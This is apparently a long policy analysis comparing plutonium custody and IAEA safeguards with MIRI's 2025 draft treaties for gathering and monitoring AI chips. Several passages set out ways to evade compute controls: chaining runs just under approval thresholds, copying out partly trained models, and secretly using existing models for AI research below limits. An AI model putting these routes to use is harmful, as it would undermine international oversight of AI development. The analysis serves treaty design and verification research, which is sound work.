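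So the failure is fairly weak evidence against custody. The experts thought that the procedures could work as an extension of ordinary inspections, but no government with plutonium feared other governments' plutonium enough to accept limits on its own. Stocks meanwhile kept growing. Berkhout put the world's surplus of separated civil plutonium at about 150 tonnes in 1997. *The Other Fissile Material* puts civil stocks at roughly 280 tonnes at the end of 2016, excluding American military surplus. The only agreed principles for managing civil plutonium are guidelines that nine states drew up in the 1990s. Those states publish their holdings every year, but nobody checks whether they follow the rest of the guidelines.

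Custody works on a large scale between friendly countries. Britain and France reprocessed fuel for foreign customers and stored the resulting plutonium. At the end of 2016 they held about 39 tonnes for others, while Japan kept 37 of its 47 tonnes abroad. But both custodians already had nuclear weapons, so nobody had much reason to fear their holding a few more tonnes, and the customers had chosen them. An agency that holds material for rivals cannot count on either advantage.

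### Title without possession: Euratom and the fuel bank

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, owns material that others hold, which is the reverse of custody. Article 86 of its 1957 treaty gives it ownership of special fissile materials, including plutonium. Under Article 87, a state, company or person that properly possesses these materials has an unlimited right to use and consume them, subject to the treaty's other rules, so Euratom keeps few of an owner's usual rights. Its Supply Agency also has the right to acquire nuclear materials, which could in principle give the European Union full control. *The Other Fissile Material* reports that Euratom has never used these provisions and that plutonium seems to be under the same rules in the EU as outside it.

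Euratom shows that "ownership" in a chip treaty may mean little in practice. A treaty could make an international body the owner of every AI chip in the world, grant the present holders unlimited use, and change almost nothing day to day. Title can still matter in unusual circumstances, as it did when Britain left Euratom.

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan also separates ownership from possession, but with much stricter rules about who gets the material. The IAEA owns and controls a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the ingredient of ordinary reactor fuel, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. Kazakhstan operates the bank, and its authorities are responsible for safety and security there. The host-state agreement defines the uranium as the IAEA's property and lists operating tasks that range from weighing cylinders to moving the whole bank elsewhere. Because Kazakhstan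 has physical possession of the uranium, the IAEA's legal protection against the host matters more than physical security.

A state can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market. The IAEA must also have concluded in its latest safeguards report that the state has diverted no declared material. The state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement that covers the fuel, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue about the state. The state then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking.

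Most of these conditions depend on findings made before the request arrives, which leaves less to argue about during a crisis. An international study of nuclear fuel recommended in 1980 that governments agree on emergency criteria beforehand, so that meeting them would trigger delivery automatically. The bank's terms are untested, though. It opened in December 2019, and The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* later reported, citing the Ulba plant, that no one had yet requested fuel. The bank also had an easier problem than the plutonium experts, because the IAEA only declines a sale when it turns down a buyer, whereas a custodian that refuses an owner is keeping the owner's property.

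### Releasing computing time

Under a custody scheme for chips, owners could use their chips over a network without removing them from the agency's building. The agency would therefore release computing time, possibly thousands of times a day, and the hardware would leave only when its owner sold it, scrapped it or quit the scheme.

Article XII.A.5 leaves plutonium with the state while it is in use and has the agency collect the idle surplus, which could go into bombs. A chip treaty that copied this clause would take the wrong chips, because an idle chip is harmless until someone switches it on, while one in use may be training a forbidden system. A chip agency would have to hold the chips that are in use, so companies would always have to go through it to serve their customers.

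The three plutonium plans suggest three ways for an agency to hold chips that states still own. In the example data centre of 100,000 H100s, a version based on Alternative B would let the owner log in at will, and the agency would only keep a record. This would be little more than inspection until the state tried to take over the building. In a version based on A, the owner would file a statement of use before a training run, listing the model, the number of FLOP and the recipient of the result. The run would start if it fell within limits written into the treaty, and the agency would compare the logs with the statement. In a version based on C, the agency's engineers would examine the code and data before the run, and a committee of member states would advise on disputes.

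If the owner writes off the chips' $3.4 billion price evenly over four years, each week the centre stands idle waiting costs about $16 million, not counting lost business. That is a strong argument against C for routine work. But checking afterwards is also risky, because a forbidden run could finish in an afternoon, before the agency had read the logs.

The agency would probably need different rules for different kinds of work. Much of a data centre's work is running finished models for customers, and nobody could file a statement for every question a customer types. A standing permission for a named model would cover this, as long as the agency could check that the owner was not training the model further. Small training runs could start automatically, while large ones would wait for approval.

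But a limit on each run would be easy to evade. Scher and colleagues require approval for training runs at 10²² FLOP and ban them at 10²⁴. A developer could stay just under the first threshold in each of a hundred runs, each continuing to train the model from the previous one, and use almost 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The plutonium experts had a similar problem with small deliveries. One of the tests in Alternative A was based on the total stock a factory would have after a return, rather than the size of the return. The equivalent for chips is a running total of the compute used to train each model, across all its training runs and data centres. To keep that total, the agency would have to know which model each program was training, and companies guard this kind of information closely.

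Custody suits chips better than plutonium in one respect. Once plutonium has left the store, the IAEA can only inspect it and object, but an agency that holds a data centre can stop a training run partway, with a switch in the building or a cryptographic key. If it stopped a two-month run after a week, the owner would have less than an eighth of the training it wanted. This works only if the agency also controls the network traffic, since the owner could otherwise copy out the partly trained model and finish training it elsewhere.

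The rules also have to settle whether the chips keep running during a dispute between the agency and the owner. If the chips stop, as a request did under Alternative C when information was missing, a group of governments inside the agency could close down a foreign company by repeatedly asking it for more information. American companies would expect this from an agency in which China had a vote, and Chinese companies would expect the same of the Americans. If the chips keep running, the owner can finish a short run before anyone meets. Letting approved work continue while new large runs wait would limit the damage on both sides. The owner of a new model would still depend on the agency's decision, which is unavoidable if the agency is to have any power to refuse.

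Drafters could ease this by borrowing the pooling rule in Article IX. An owner would exchange its claim to particular machines for an equal amount of computing time, measured in H100-equivalents, anywhere in the agency's system. A company whose data centre broke down could carry on in another. The plutonium experts kept their stores where the plutonium already was, partly because transporting it is dangerous and expensive, but sending a program to another country costs little. Banks that have lent money against particular chips would object to pooling, and owners of new chips would want protection against being repaid in time on old ones.

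Chip owners would be no more eager for custody than plutonium owners were in 1982. But a state that turned down plutonium storage could keep its plutonium at home and continue to use it legally. A chip treaty could remove that option by making custody the only legal way to run a large cluster. Owners would then have to choose between the agency's terms and switching their chips off, and might give the agency a power to refuse that no plutonium owner would have tolerated.

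## How do inspected national facilities work under the IAEA?

After the plutonium storage talks failed, governments kept their plutonium in their own plants. In countries without nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors check it there, which makes the IAEA the main working example of the safeguards model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges these countries to accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each country signs its own agreement with the agency, based on the template in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

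### Declaration and accounting

A state first gives the IAEA a report listing all its nuclear material, apart from ore still in mining or processing, and the IAEA builds an inventory from this. The state also describes each plant's purpose, location, capacity and layout, and inspectors may visit to compare the description with the building. Originally, a state could wait to describe a new plant until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. A later rule requires a description as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying that rule in 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). In June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but air strikes began on the day inspectors were due to visit. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, as the Associated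 Press (2026) reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*.

The accounts divide each site into zones called material balance areas, where the operator can measure whatever enters and leaves. The state reports each month's changes, and from time to time the operator counts everything in the zone. Inspectors compare the count with the books:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − stock found at the count

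Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 290. The books show 510 kilograms, but the count finds 507. The missing 3 kilograms might be stuck in pipes, the scales might be slightly off, or someone might have taken them. The IAEA therefore states the amount unaccounted for together with its margin of error. In a big plant, this margin can exceed the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5%, the uncertainty is 40 kilograms.

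Inspectors cannot remeasure every container at every visit, so they seal containers and install cameras where the state has agreed to them. If a seal is intact and the camera recorded nothing unusual, the last measurement still holds. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. The plant's staff could break a seal in seconds, but inspectors would find out when they next checked it.

### Inspection and the Board

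Most inspections are routine visits to points in the plant that the state and the IAEA have agreed on. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, measure material and check the seals. The IAEA usually gives a week's notice, or 24 hours for most plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. It can make some routine visits unannounced. The state may reject individual inspectors and send its own people to accompany the rest.

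INFCIRC/153 also caps routine inspection time. A reactor gets at most 50 person-days a year. For other plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the annual cap is 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is higher. For plutonium, E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput in kilograms. The cap therefore only doubles when the amount of plutonium quadruples, from 600 person-days at 400 kilograms to 1,200 at 1,600 kilograms.

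If routine visits don't resolve the IAEA's questions, it can ask for the state's agreement to a special inspection, which may cover other places in the country. If the state refuses, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors can declare the access essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay.

The Board can find that a state has not complied with its agreement. It can also find that the IAEA is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons. This second finding doesn't require proof that the state is building a bomb, so shutting inspectors out can be enough. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's own assistance and suspend a state's membership rights, but it cannot impose sanctions or close a plant. The Security Council can order sanctions unless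 one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and the Council passed six resolutions by 2010. Iran kept enriching uranium despite the Council's demand that it stop.

### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA defines success by two numbers. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing. The table takes quantities and conversion times from the IAEA's 2022 glossary and timeliness goals from the 2001 edition.

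| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxides and similar compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

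The conversion times assume that a state has prepared everything except the material. It has built the workshops, practised with substitute metals, and made and tested the bomb's other parts. This is a cautious assumption about breakout time, but the goals only set how soon inspectors should raise the alarm. They leave no time for other governments to decide how to respond. If a state took plutonium metal the day after a monthly check, it could finish the components more than two weeks before the next check.

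Critics also think the quantities are too large. NRDC, an American environmental group, argues in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* for cutting those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. That would put a bomb's worth of plutonium at around one kilogram. If the critics are right, a state could take enough for a bomb even if the IAEA met all its targets.

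### What the Additional Protocol added after Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at the Tuwaitha complex they had been visiting. Inspections had focused on checking whether a state's declaration was correct, and did little to establish whether it was complete. In 1993 the IAEA began reforms. It could make some under its existing powers, and those that needed new consent from states became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

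Under the protocol, a state also reports its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research even where no nuclear material is involved, its factories for equipment such as centrifuge rotors, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, which is called complementary access, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles of uranium, which are hard to clean away completely. States can refuse the protocol, and Brazil and Argentina, for example, have not signed it.

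Complementary access worked in Iran, at least for detection. Inspectors used it in 2019 and 2020 at three places Iran had not declared, and found man-made uranium particles at each, according to the IAEA's director general. Inspectors lost this kind of access when Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance over the undeclared material and activities until 12 June 2025, about five years after inspectors took the samples.

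### The system's scale and record

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. By its count, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or a little over two per site. Of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75. For nearly all the others, it could conclude this only for declared material. The number was still 75 for 2025, with 63 evaluations unfinished, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

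Inspectors have a better record with declared material than with hidden sites. In 1992, samples from North Korea's plutonium laboratory did not match its declaration and suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea later announced that it was leaving the NPT. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, Libya's secret purchases of enrichment equipment, and a building in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. The IAEA later judged that the building was very likely a reactor. The record on declared material may look better than it is, because nobody would know of a diversion that succeeded.

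The system also depends on the state continuing to admit inspectors. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, but in the quarter before November 2026 inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran argued that inspections could not continue while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, and it wanted assurances that information about its programme would stay confidential. A government under threat has some reason to worry that inspection records could help an enemy target its nuclear sites, and it would have the same reason to worry about inspections of its data centres.

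### What inspectors cannot do

IAEA inspectors have none of the four rights over a chip or a kilogram of plutonium. Under INFCIRC/153, they may not operate a plant or direct its staff, and they have to ask the operator to do anything they need done, such as moving a container. They do not hold the material. They can seal a shipment before it leaves the country, but they may not delay it. If they see someone take plutonium out of a store, they can only report it.

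Data centre inspectors with the same powers as IAEA inspectors could report a forbidden training run but not stop it. The IAEA's Board meets regularly every quarter, so a two-month run like Grok 4's could begin and end between meetings, although a board can call a special meeting. The 1946 board expected inspection to fail partly because nations would keep their plants. Later reforms have addressed other parts of its objection, but not this one.

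### From uranium accounts to chip accounts

Most steps of nuclear safeguards have an equivalent for chips.

| Nuclear safeguards | Equivalent for data centres | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of material and plant design | List of sites, chip types and serial numbers | Well, if chipmakers' sales records support it |
| Material accounts | Register of chips, and a log of how they spent their time | Well for the chips, poorly for what they computed |
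| Weighing and sampling | Checks on workloads | Poorly without access to private code and data |
| Seals and cameras | Sealed racks, cameras at the exits | Well against removal, poorly against misuse |

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each chip can carry a serial number and chips don't get stuck in pipes, as plutonium can. A complete count of chips therefore has no margin of error. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could first locate chips through owners' declarations or by monitoring the factories, and then keep track of them.

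Counting nuclear material also provides evidence about its use, because a state that wants to make a bomb from declared plutonium has to remove some of it, and the records then no longer match the stock. A chip register, by contrast, stays correct when a company switches its chips to forbidden work. The nearest nuclear case is an enrichment plant that has permission to make reactor fuel but makes bomb material instead. Inspectors can detect this because the uranium is more highly enriched and particles of it settle on surfaces, whereas a forbidden training run does not physically change a chip.

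An older kind of IAEA agreement is therefore closer to what a chip treaty needs. According to an IAEA comparison of the agreements, a state with this kind promises not to use particular plants or materials for any military purpose. India, Israel and Pakistan still have such agreements. Although the promise is about use, inspectors still rely heavily on tracking nuclear material to check it.

Under compute accounting, chip-hours missing from a data centre's log are the equivalent of nuclear material unaccounted for. The log only records what the operator claims, so someone has to check it. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running some of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust.

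This would take little computing. Suppose the company in the earlier example disguises a run of 10²⁴ FLOP as ordinary work. The run uses about 280,000 of the year's 876 million chip-hours, or 0.032%. If inspectors re-run *n* chip-hours picked at random, and a false entry always fails the test, their chance of catching at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − 0.00032)ⁿ. They would need about 7,200 chip-hours for a 90% chance, which the IAEA's 2001 glossary calls a high detection probability, and about 700 for a 20% chance, which it calls low.

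Access is the harder problem, because the company would have to hand over code and data for thousands of random samples, and the work would have to give the same result when repeated. Even then, a successful re-run proves only that the log is accurate, and an inspector still has to recognise that the logged program is training a forbidden model. INFCIRC/153 protects commercial secrets by letting a state put a special accounting zone around a sensitive process, so that inspectors measure only what enters and leaves. This works for uranium because what goes in has to come out or stay inside. Inspectors who measured only the electricity and data entering a sealed room of chips would learn much less. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that tamper-detecting meters could report a chip's energy use and communications, but not the computation itself.

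Another option is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry answers to customers but could not support training one model across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. At half their rated speed, 128 H100s would need more than a century for a training run like Grok 4's, so this option would be very effective against the largest runs. But a single group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, so it would not enforce the much lower compute limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

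The IAEA's two numbers are also harder to set for chips. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a fixed amount, but the number of chips that matters depends on how long they run. About 390 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. If detection time should match conversion time, as the IAEA's older glossary recommends, inspectors would have less than three hours to detect that run at a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and two months to detect one the size of Grok 4's. Monthly visits might be enough for the larger run, but inspectors would need automatic monitoring for the smaller one.

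The IAEA has gained most of its experience outside the countries that matter most for chips. The United States and China have more than four fifths of the world's AI computing capacity, and both are among the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. In those five states, the IAEA checks only selected facilities, and the governments can withdraw material from inspection. A chip treaty would need much more access in the United States and China than the IAEA has ever had there.

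Other states can also withdraw material from inspection for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine fuel. They promise not to make bombs from it, and the IAEA tracks the total quantity without learning about the military work. Armed forces would probably demand a similar exemption for classified computing. Submarine fuel needs further processing before it can go into a bomb, but exempt chips could be used for a forbidden run immediately, and inspectors would have no right to see the log.

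## Which design do the 2025 drafts for gathering AI chips adopt?

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published two draft treaties for gathering AI chips into declared facilities, and both follow the safeguards model. Owners would keep and operate their chips, with inspectors on site. But the treaty body could also hold up the movement of chips and require an owner to switch them off, which the IAEA has no equivalent power to do.

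*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). In November, Scher and colleagues kept most of its clauses but replaced the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China and served by a Coalition Technical Body (CTB). Both drafts aim to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They set the same limits on new training runs and ban further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP, but allow people to keep using existing models.

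### Where the 16-chip line comes from

The rules on chips apply to any covered chip cluster, a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or are in servers whose links carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building make a covered cluster. Two such servers have exactly 16 chips, so they are neither covered by the definition, which starts above 16, nor exempt under Article V, which exempts clusters below 16.

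The figure of 16 H100s comes mainly from the training limits. That many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where training requires approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where it is banned. Scher and colleagues accept that people with undeclared chips could reach the lower limit, but expect a two-year run to the higher one to be impractical. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and few individuals own 16 H100s. MIRI's *Summary* of the November draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

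A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that authorities could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that clusters of 16 are probably too small to monitor reliably. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher had given a lower limit of 8 H100-equivalents, and a footnote in the September draft describes 16 as twice the book's clearly safe figure. The November notes leave open a return to 8.

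Any limit on cluster size would have to fall as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what first took 16 H100s would take about five after a year, two after two years and less than one after three. Both drafts therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well as hardware. In an emergency, the head of the treaty body could change the cluster limit for 30 days before the governing council had to approve the change.

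A reader of MIRI's explanation objected that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, and that nobody should build a plan around enforcing a limit that low. If the objection is right, all three models fail, because no agency could own, hold or inspect every chip.

### Gathering and registering the chips

Under Article V, each country has 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find every covered cluster on its territory and place it in a declared facility. By the same deadline, it must submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and of how they are connected. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors must be able to reach each facility, for example within 12 hours from an international airport. If there are too many facilities to monitor, the treaty body can tell the country to merge some.

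Most chips would be consolidated through paperwork and inspections, without being moved. Scher and colleagues write in their notes to Article V that governments need not take ownership, and that large data centres can stay where they are in private hands. Smaller clusters may have to move into a bigger data centre, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. A university with three H100 servers, for instance, could try to get its own server room declared or send the servers to a commercial data centre. In the second case the university would still own its chips, but a company, rather than the treaty body, would have possession of them.

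The 120 days leave a dangerous gap, because the example data centre of 100,000 H100s could complete two training runs the size of Grok 4's in that time. Both would be illegal from the first day, but inspectors might not yet be there to notice. Scher and colleagues suggest an alternative that gives sites with more than 100,000 chips 10 days and those with more than 10,000 another 30. They worry that a staged timetable would give states more opportunity to hide chips. Staging still looks like an improvement, since the biggest sites are the most dangerous and the easiest to find, and the later stages could fit within the original 120 days.

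Owners have limited freedom to move registered chips. The country must give 14 days' notice of any transfer, even between two of its own cities, except in an emergency. Under the September draft, the transfer can go ahead only if ISIA has had a chance to observe it. The November draft also requires the CTB's approval. Article VI narrows this difference, because in both drafts it requires authorisation for sales and transfers but presumes approval between member countries.

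Owners also may not scrap chips on their own. A broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty body certifies that it has been destroyed, and nobody can salvage parts without permission. Otherwise a state could report thousands of chips as scrap and install them somewhere else. The MIRI drafts come closest to custody in their control over shipments. A shipment of chips would have to wait for the treaty body, whereas IAEA inspectors may not delay a shipment of plutonium.

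### Following new chips from the factory

Gathering today's chips would achieve little if factories kept supplying new ones in secret. Article VI therefore has inspectors follow each AI chip from fabrication, through testing, packaging and assembly, until it is installed in a declared facility. They also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory, a component AI chips need. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips until inspectors can monitor it.

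Tracking new chips looks easier than finding old ones. In his August talk, Scher guessed that about three factories made all the main processors for AI chips, and said inspectors could track everything leaving them. He called the estimate speculative, and according to the November notes, China has its own emerging supply chain. Unlike the uranium mines in the 1946 plan, the factories would stay privately owned.

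Chip-making machines get stricter treatment than chips. Scher and colleagues reason that chips are useful for a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for many, and that a state might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. Sales of these machines are not presumed approved, even within one country. The November draft requires both the United States and China to consent to each sale, so an American factory would need Beijing's agreement to buy a Dutch lithography machine. Governments that have spent years building up their own chip industries would probably resist this more than data centre inspections. The November draft also lets the council cap the world's yearly output of AI chips.

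Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor machines. They could still rent computing time on chips that inspectors monitor in member countries, although Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this too.

### Checking what the chips do

Article VII provides for continuous on-site verification of everything the chips in a declared facility do. The treaty body chooses the methods, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters for power, heat and network traffic, and devices on the chips themselves. Operators may have to declare their workloads, and inspectors may re-run some of them. The treaty body can also limit how fast chips calculate or communicate, and the numerical precision they use, so that they can run finished models but cannot easily train large new ones.

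This is much more intrusive than the IAEA's visits to a typical reactor. The November notes compare it to American domestic regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and a meat company may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. The slaughterhouse is a good comparison because the company owns and runs it but cannot operate it without an inspector.

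Under the strongest power in Article VII, chips must be powered off if the treaty body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance that the chips are being used within the rules. Inspectors then check that they stay off. The treaty body does not have to show that anyone has broken a rule. By contrast, a nuclear plant can keep running after the IAEA's Board makes a similar finding.

Neither draft specifies who turns off the power. Presumably the operator does, since nothing in Article VII gives inspectors control of the building. If the operator refused, the treaty body would have to treat the refusal as a violation and use the dispute and enforcement clauses. The November draft adds the possibility of disabling chips remotely.

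The treaty covers military and intelligence sites, with no exemption like the one nuclear safeguards allow for submarine fuel. Article VII lets the treaty body vary its methods according to how sensitive a site is and how likely it is to do AI work. Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at military and intelligence sites. They admit that different rules for different sites could seem unfair. Lighter checks also seem unlikely to satisfy a rival if the site has enough chips for a large training run.

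### Who would hold each of the four rights

| Right | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Owner | Owner |
| Possession | Owner, or a data centre that houses the owner's chips | Same |
| Permission to use | Owner, within limits; ISIA approves training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Owner, within limits; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve these runs |
| Right to remove or disable | Owner, but ISIA must have a chance to observe transfers, and supervises destruction | Owner, but the CTB must approve transfers, and oversees destruction |

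Judged by who would own and hold the chips, both drafts follow the safeguards model. A national government might still take ownership of chips in order to comply. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States could centralise its chips through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. The chips would then belong to the American government, not the treaty body.

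Permission to use the chips is more divided. Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and give supervised access to its data. This is close to Alternative C in the plutonium storage talks, under which the IAEA would have examined each request before releasing anything. Under the September draft, a run is approved if ISIA does not respond within 30 days, but ISIA can extend the period as often as it likes, and the developer's government may appeal against excessive delay. Under the November draft, inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse.

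The treaty body could therefore control large training runs without taking charge of the chips. Owners would not normally need approval for each task in other work, such as answering customers' questions. For a company that only ran finished models, the main changes might be inspections, slower cables and forms for moving equipment.

### One agency or two great powers

The drafts differ most in who carries out inspections. The September draft gives this job to ISIA. Every member country has one vote in ISIA's general conference, but a 15-member council takes most decisions by majority. The council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto there, and ten elected seats.

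Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the parties monitor the chips and the CTB coordinates their work. The council initially consists of the United States and China, which must agree on every new decision, and each can veto what the CTB does. Each also runs its own verification programme with its own intelligence services, and the CTB must share everything it learns with both. The notes cite as precedents American–Soviet treaties that left verification to the two governments, such as START I, a 1991 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons. In August, Scher had contrasted those treaties with his team's plan for an international agency like the IAEA.

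The change removes the fear of being outvoted, which helped defeat the 1946 plan. The United States or China could lose votes inside ISIA, but with a veto neither would have to obey an order it opposed.

The veto also weakens the power-off rule in the two countries that have most of the chips. If the CTB decided it could no longer verify a large American data centre, the United States could presumably veto the decision, and China could do the same for its own sites. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, need only a majority of ISIA's council, but the November draft requires both powers to agree, so each could block a visit to its own territory. China could still respond to an American veto by refusing inspections itself or leaving the agreement, much as either side could under START I, but this would put the whole agreement at risk over one data centre.

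The November draft does not give countries other than the United States and China the reciprocal inspections of START I. France or Japan, for example, would admit American and Chinese inspectors to its data centres without having a seat on the council. The council could add members, but the notes do not specify which countries could join.

Commercial secrets would also be less safe under the CTB. ISIA would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, while the CTB would share it with both powers. Details of an American company's training methods could therefore reach the Chinese government, and a Chinese company's could reach the American government. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, but they could still remember useful ideas. Because the CTB would share this information, rivals could trust its reports more easily,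 but developers would have more reason to fear the CTB.

### Why the drafts keep the chips

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that would destroy the chips and shut down the factories. They write that a state which then broke the rules might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure, giving other states plenty of time to intervene. Under their own draft, a state that expelled the inspectors would still have its data centres and could finish a training run like Grok 4's in two months.

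The drafts would keep the chips mainly because existing AI services are useful and running them seemed safe. Access to chips is also meant to persuade countries to join, since members could own and make them under inspection while outsiders could not. Scher compared the money at stake with that under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. A market's sales and a company's stock market value measure different things, but the gap is big enough to suggest that a ban on chips would face much stronger opposition.

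Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how governments would respond to a breach. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good verification and political will would be enough to stop a rogue state. They argue that consolidation would help because other states could more easily watch or disable chips in known places. But the MIRI drafts gather chips within each country and, unlike the 1946 plan, do not even out the numbers between countries. They therefore depend more on other states acting in time, and two months is a short time for governments to agree on drastic action.

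### Does running existing models still look safe?

The case for keeping the chips also assumes that using existing models will not bring superintelligence much closer. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, the models did not obviously seem capable enough to do so. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on detecting training, which is much easier than working out what a model is helping someone to do. Scher and colleagues expected this to change, and warned that if models could automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training.

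Evidence from 2026 suggests this is happening. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. That help would then account for roughly 40% of Anthropic's current progress (0.8 of the old pace, out of a total of 2).

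These figures are uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Models also remain weak at some parts of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. METR separately reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low.

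Anthropic also had advantages that a developer under the treaty would lack, including the freedom to train large models and try new methods, so the METR figures don't show how fast research would go once those things were illegal. They do show that using AI models can substantially advance AI development, which was doubtful under the August 2025 assumption. The drafts would also let people keep using whatever models existed when the treaty took effect. MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect a year or two after it wrote, and set its training limits low partly to allow for better methods by then. But it set no similar limit on how capable the exempt models could be.

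A government could secretly continue AI research inside the example data centre by having existing models write code and propose new training methods, then testing the methods in runs just below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval. Each run would take about 2,800 chip-hours, so 1% of the centre's yearly capacity would allow about 3,100 runs. Slow cables between groups of chips would hardly hinder the tests, because one small group could handle each of them. The research would violate Article VIII, but inspectors would find out only if they read what people asked the models to do or recognised the new methods in the test runs.

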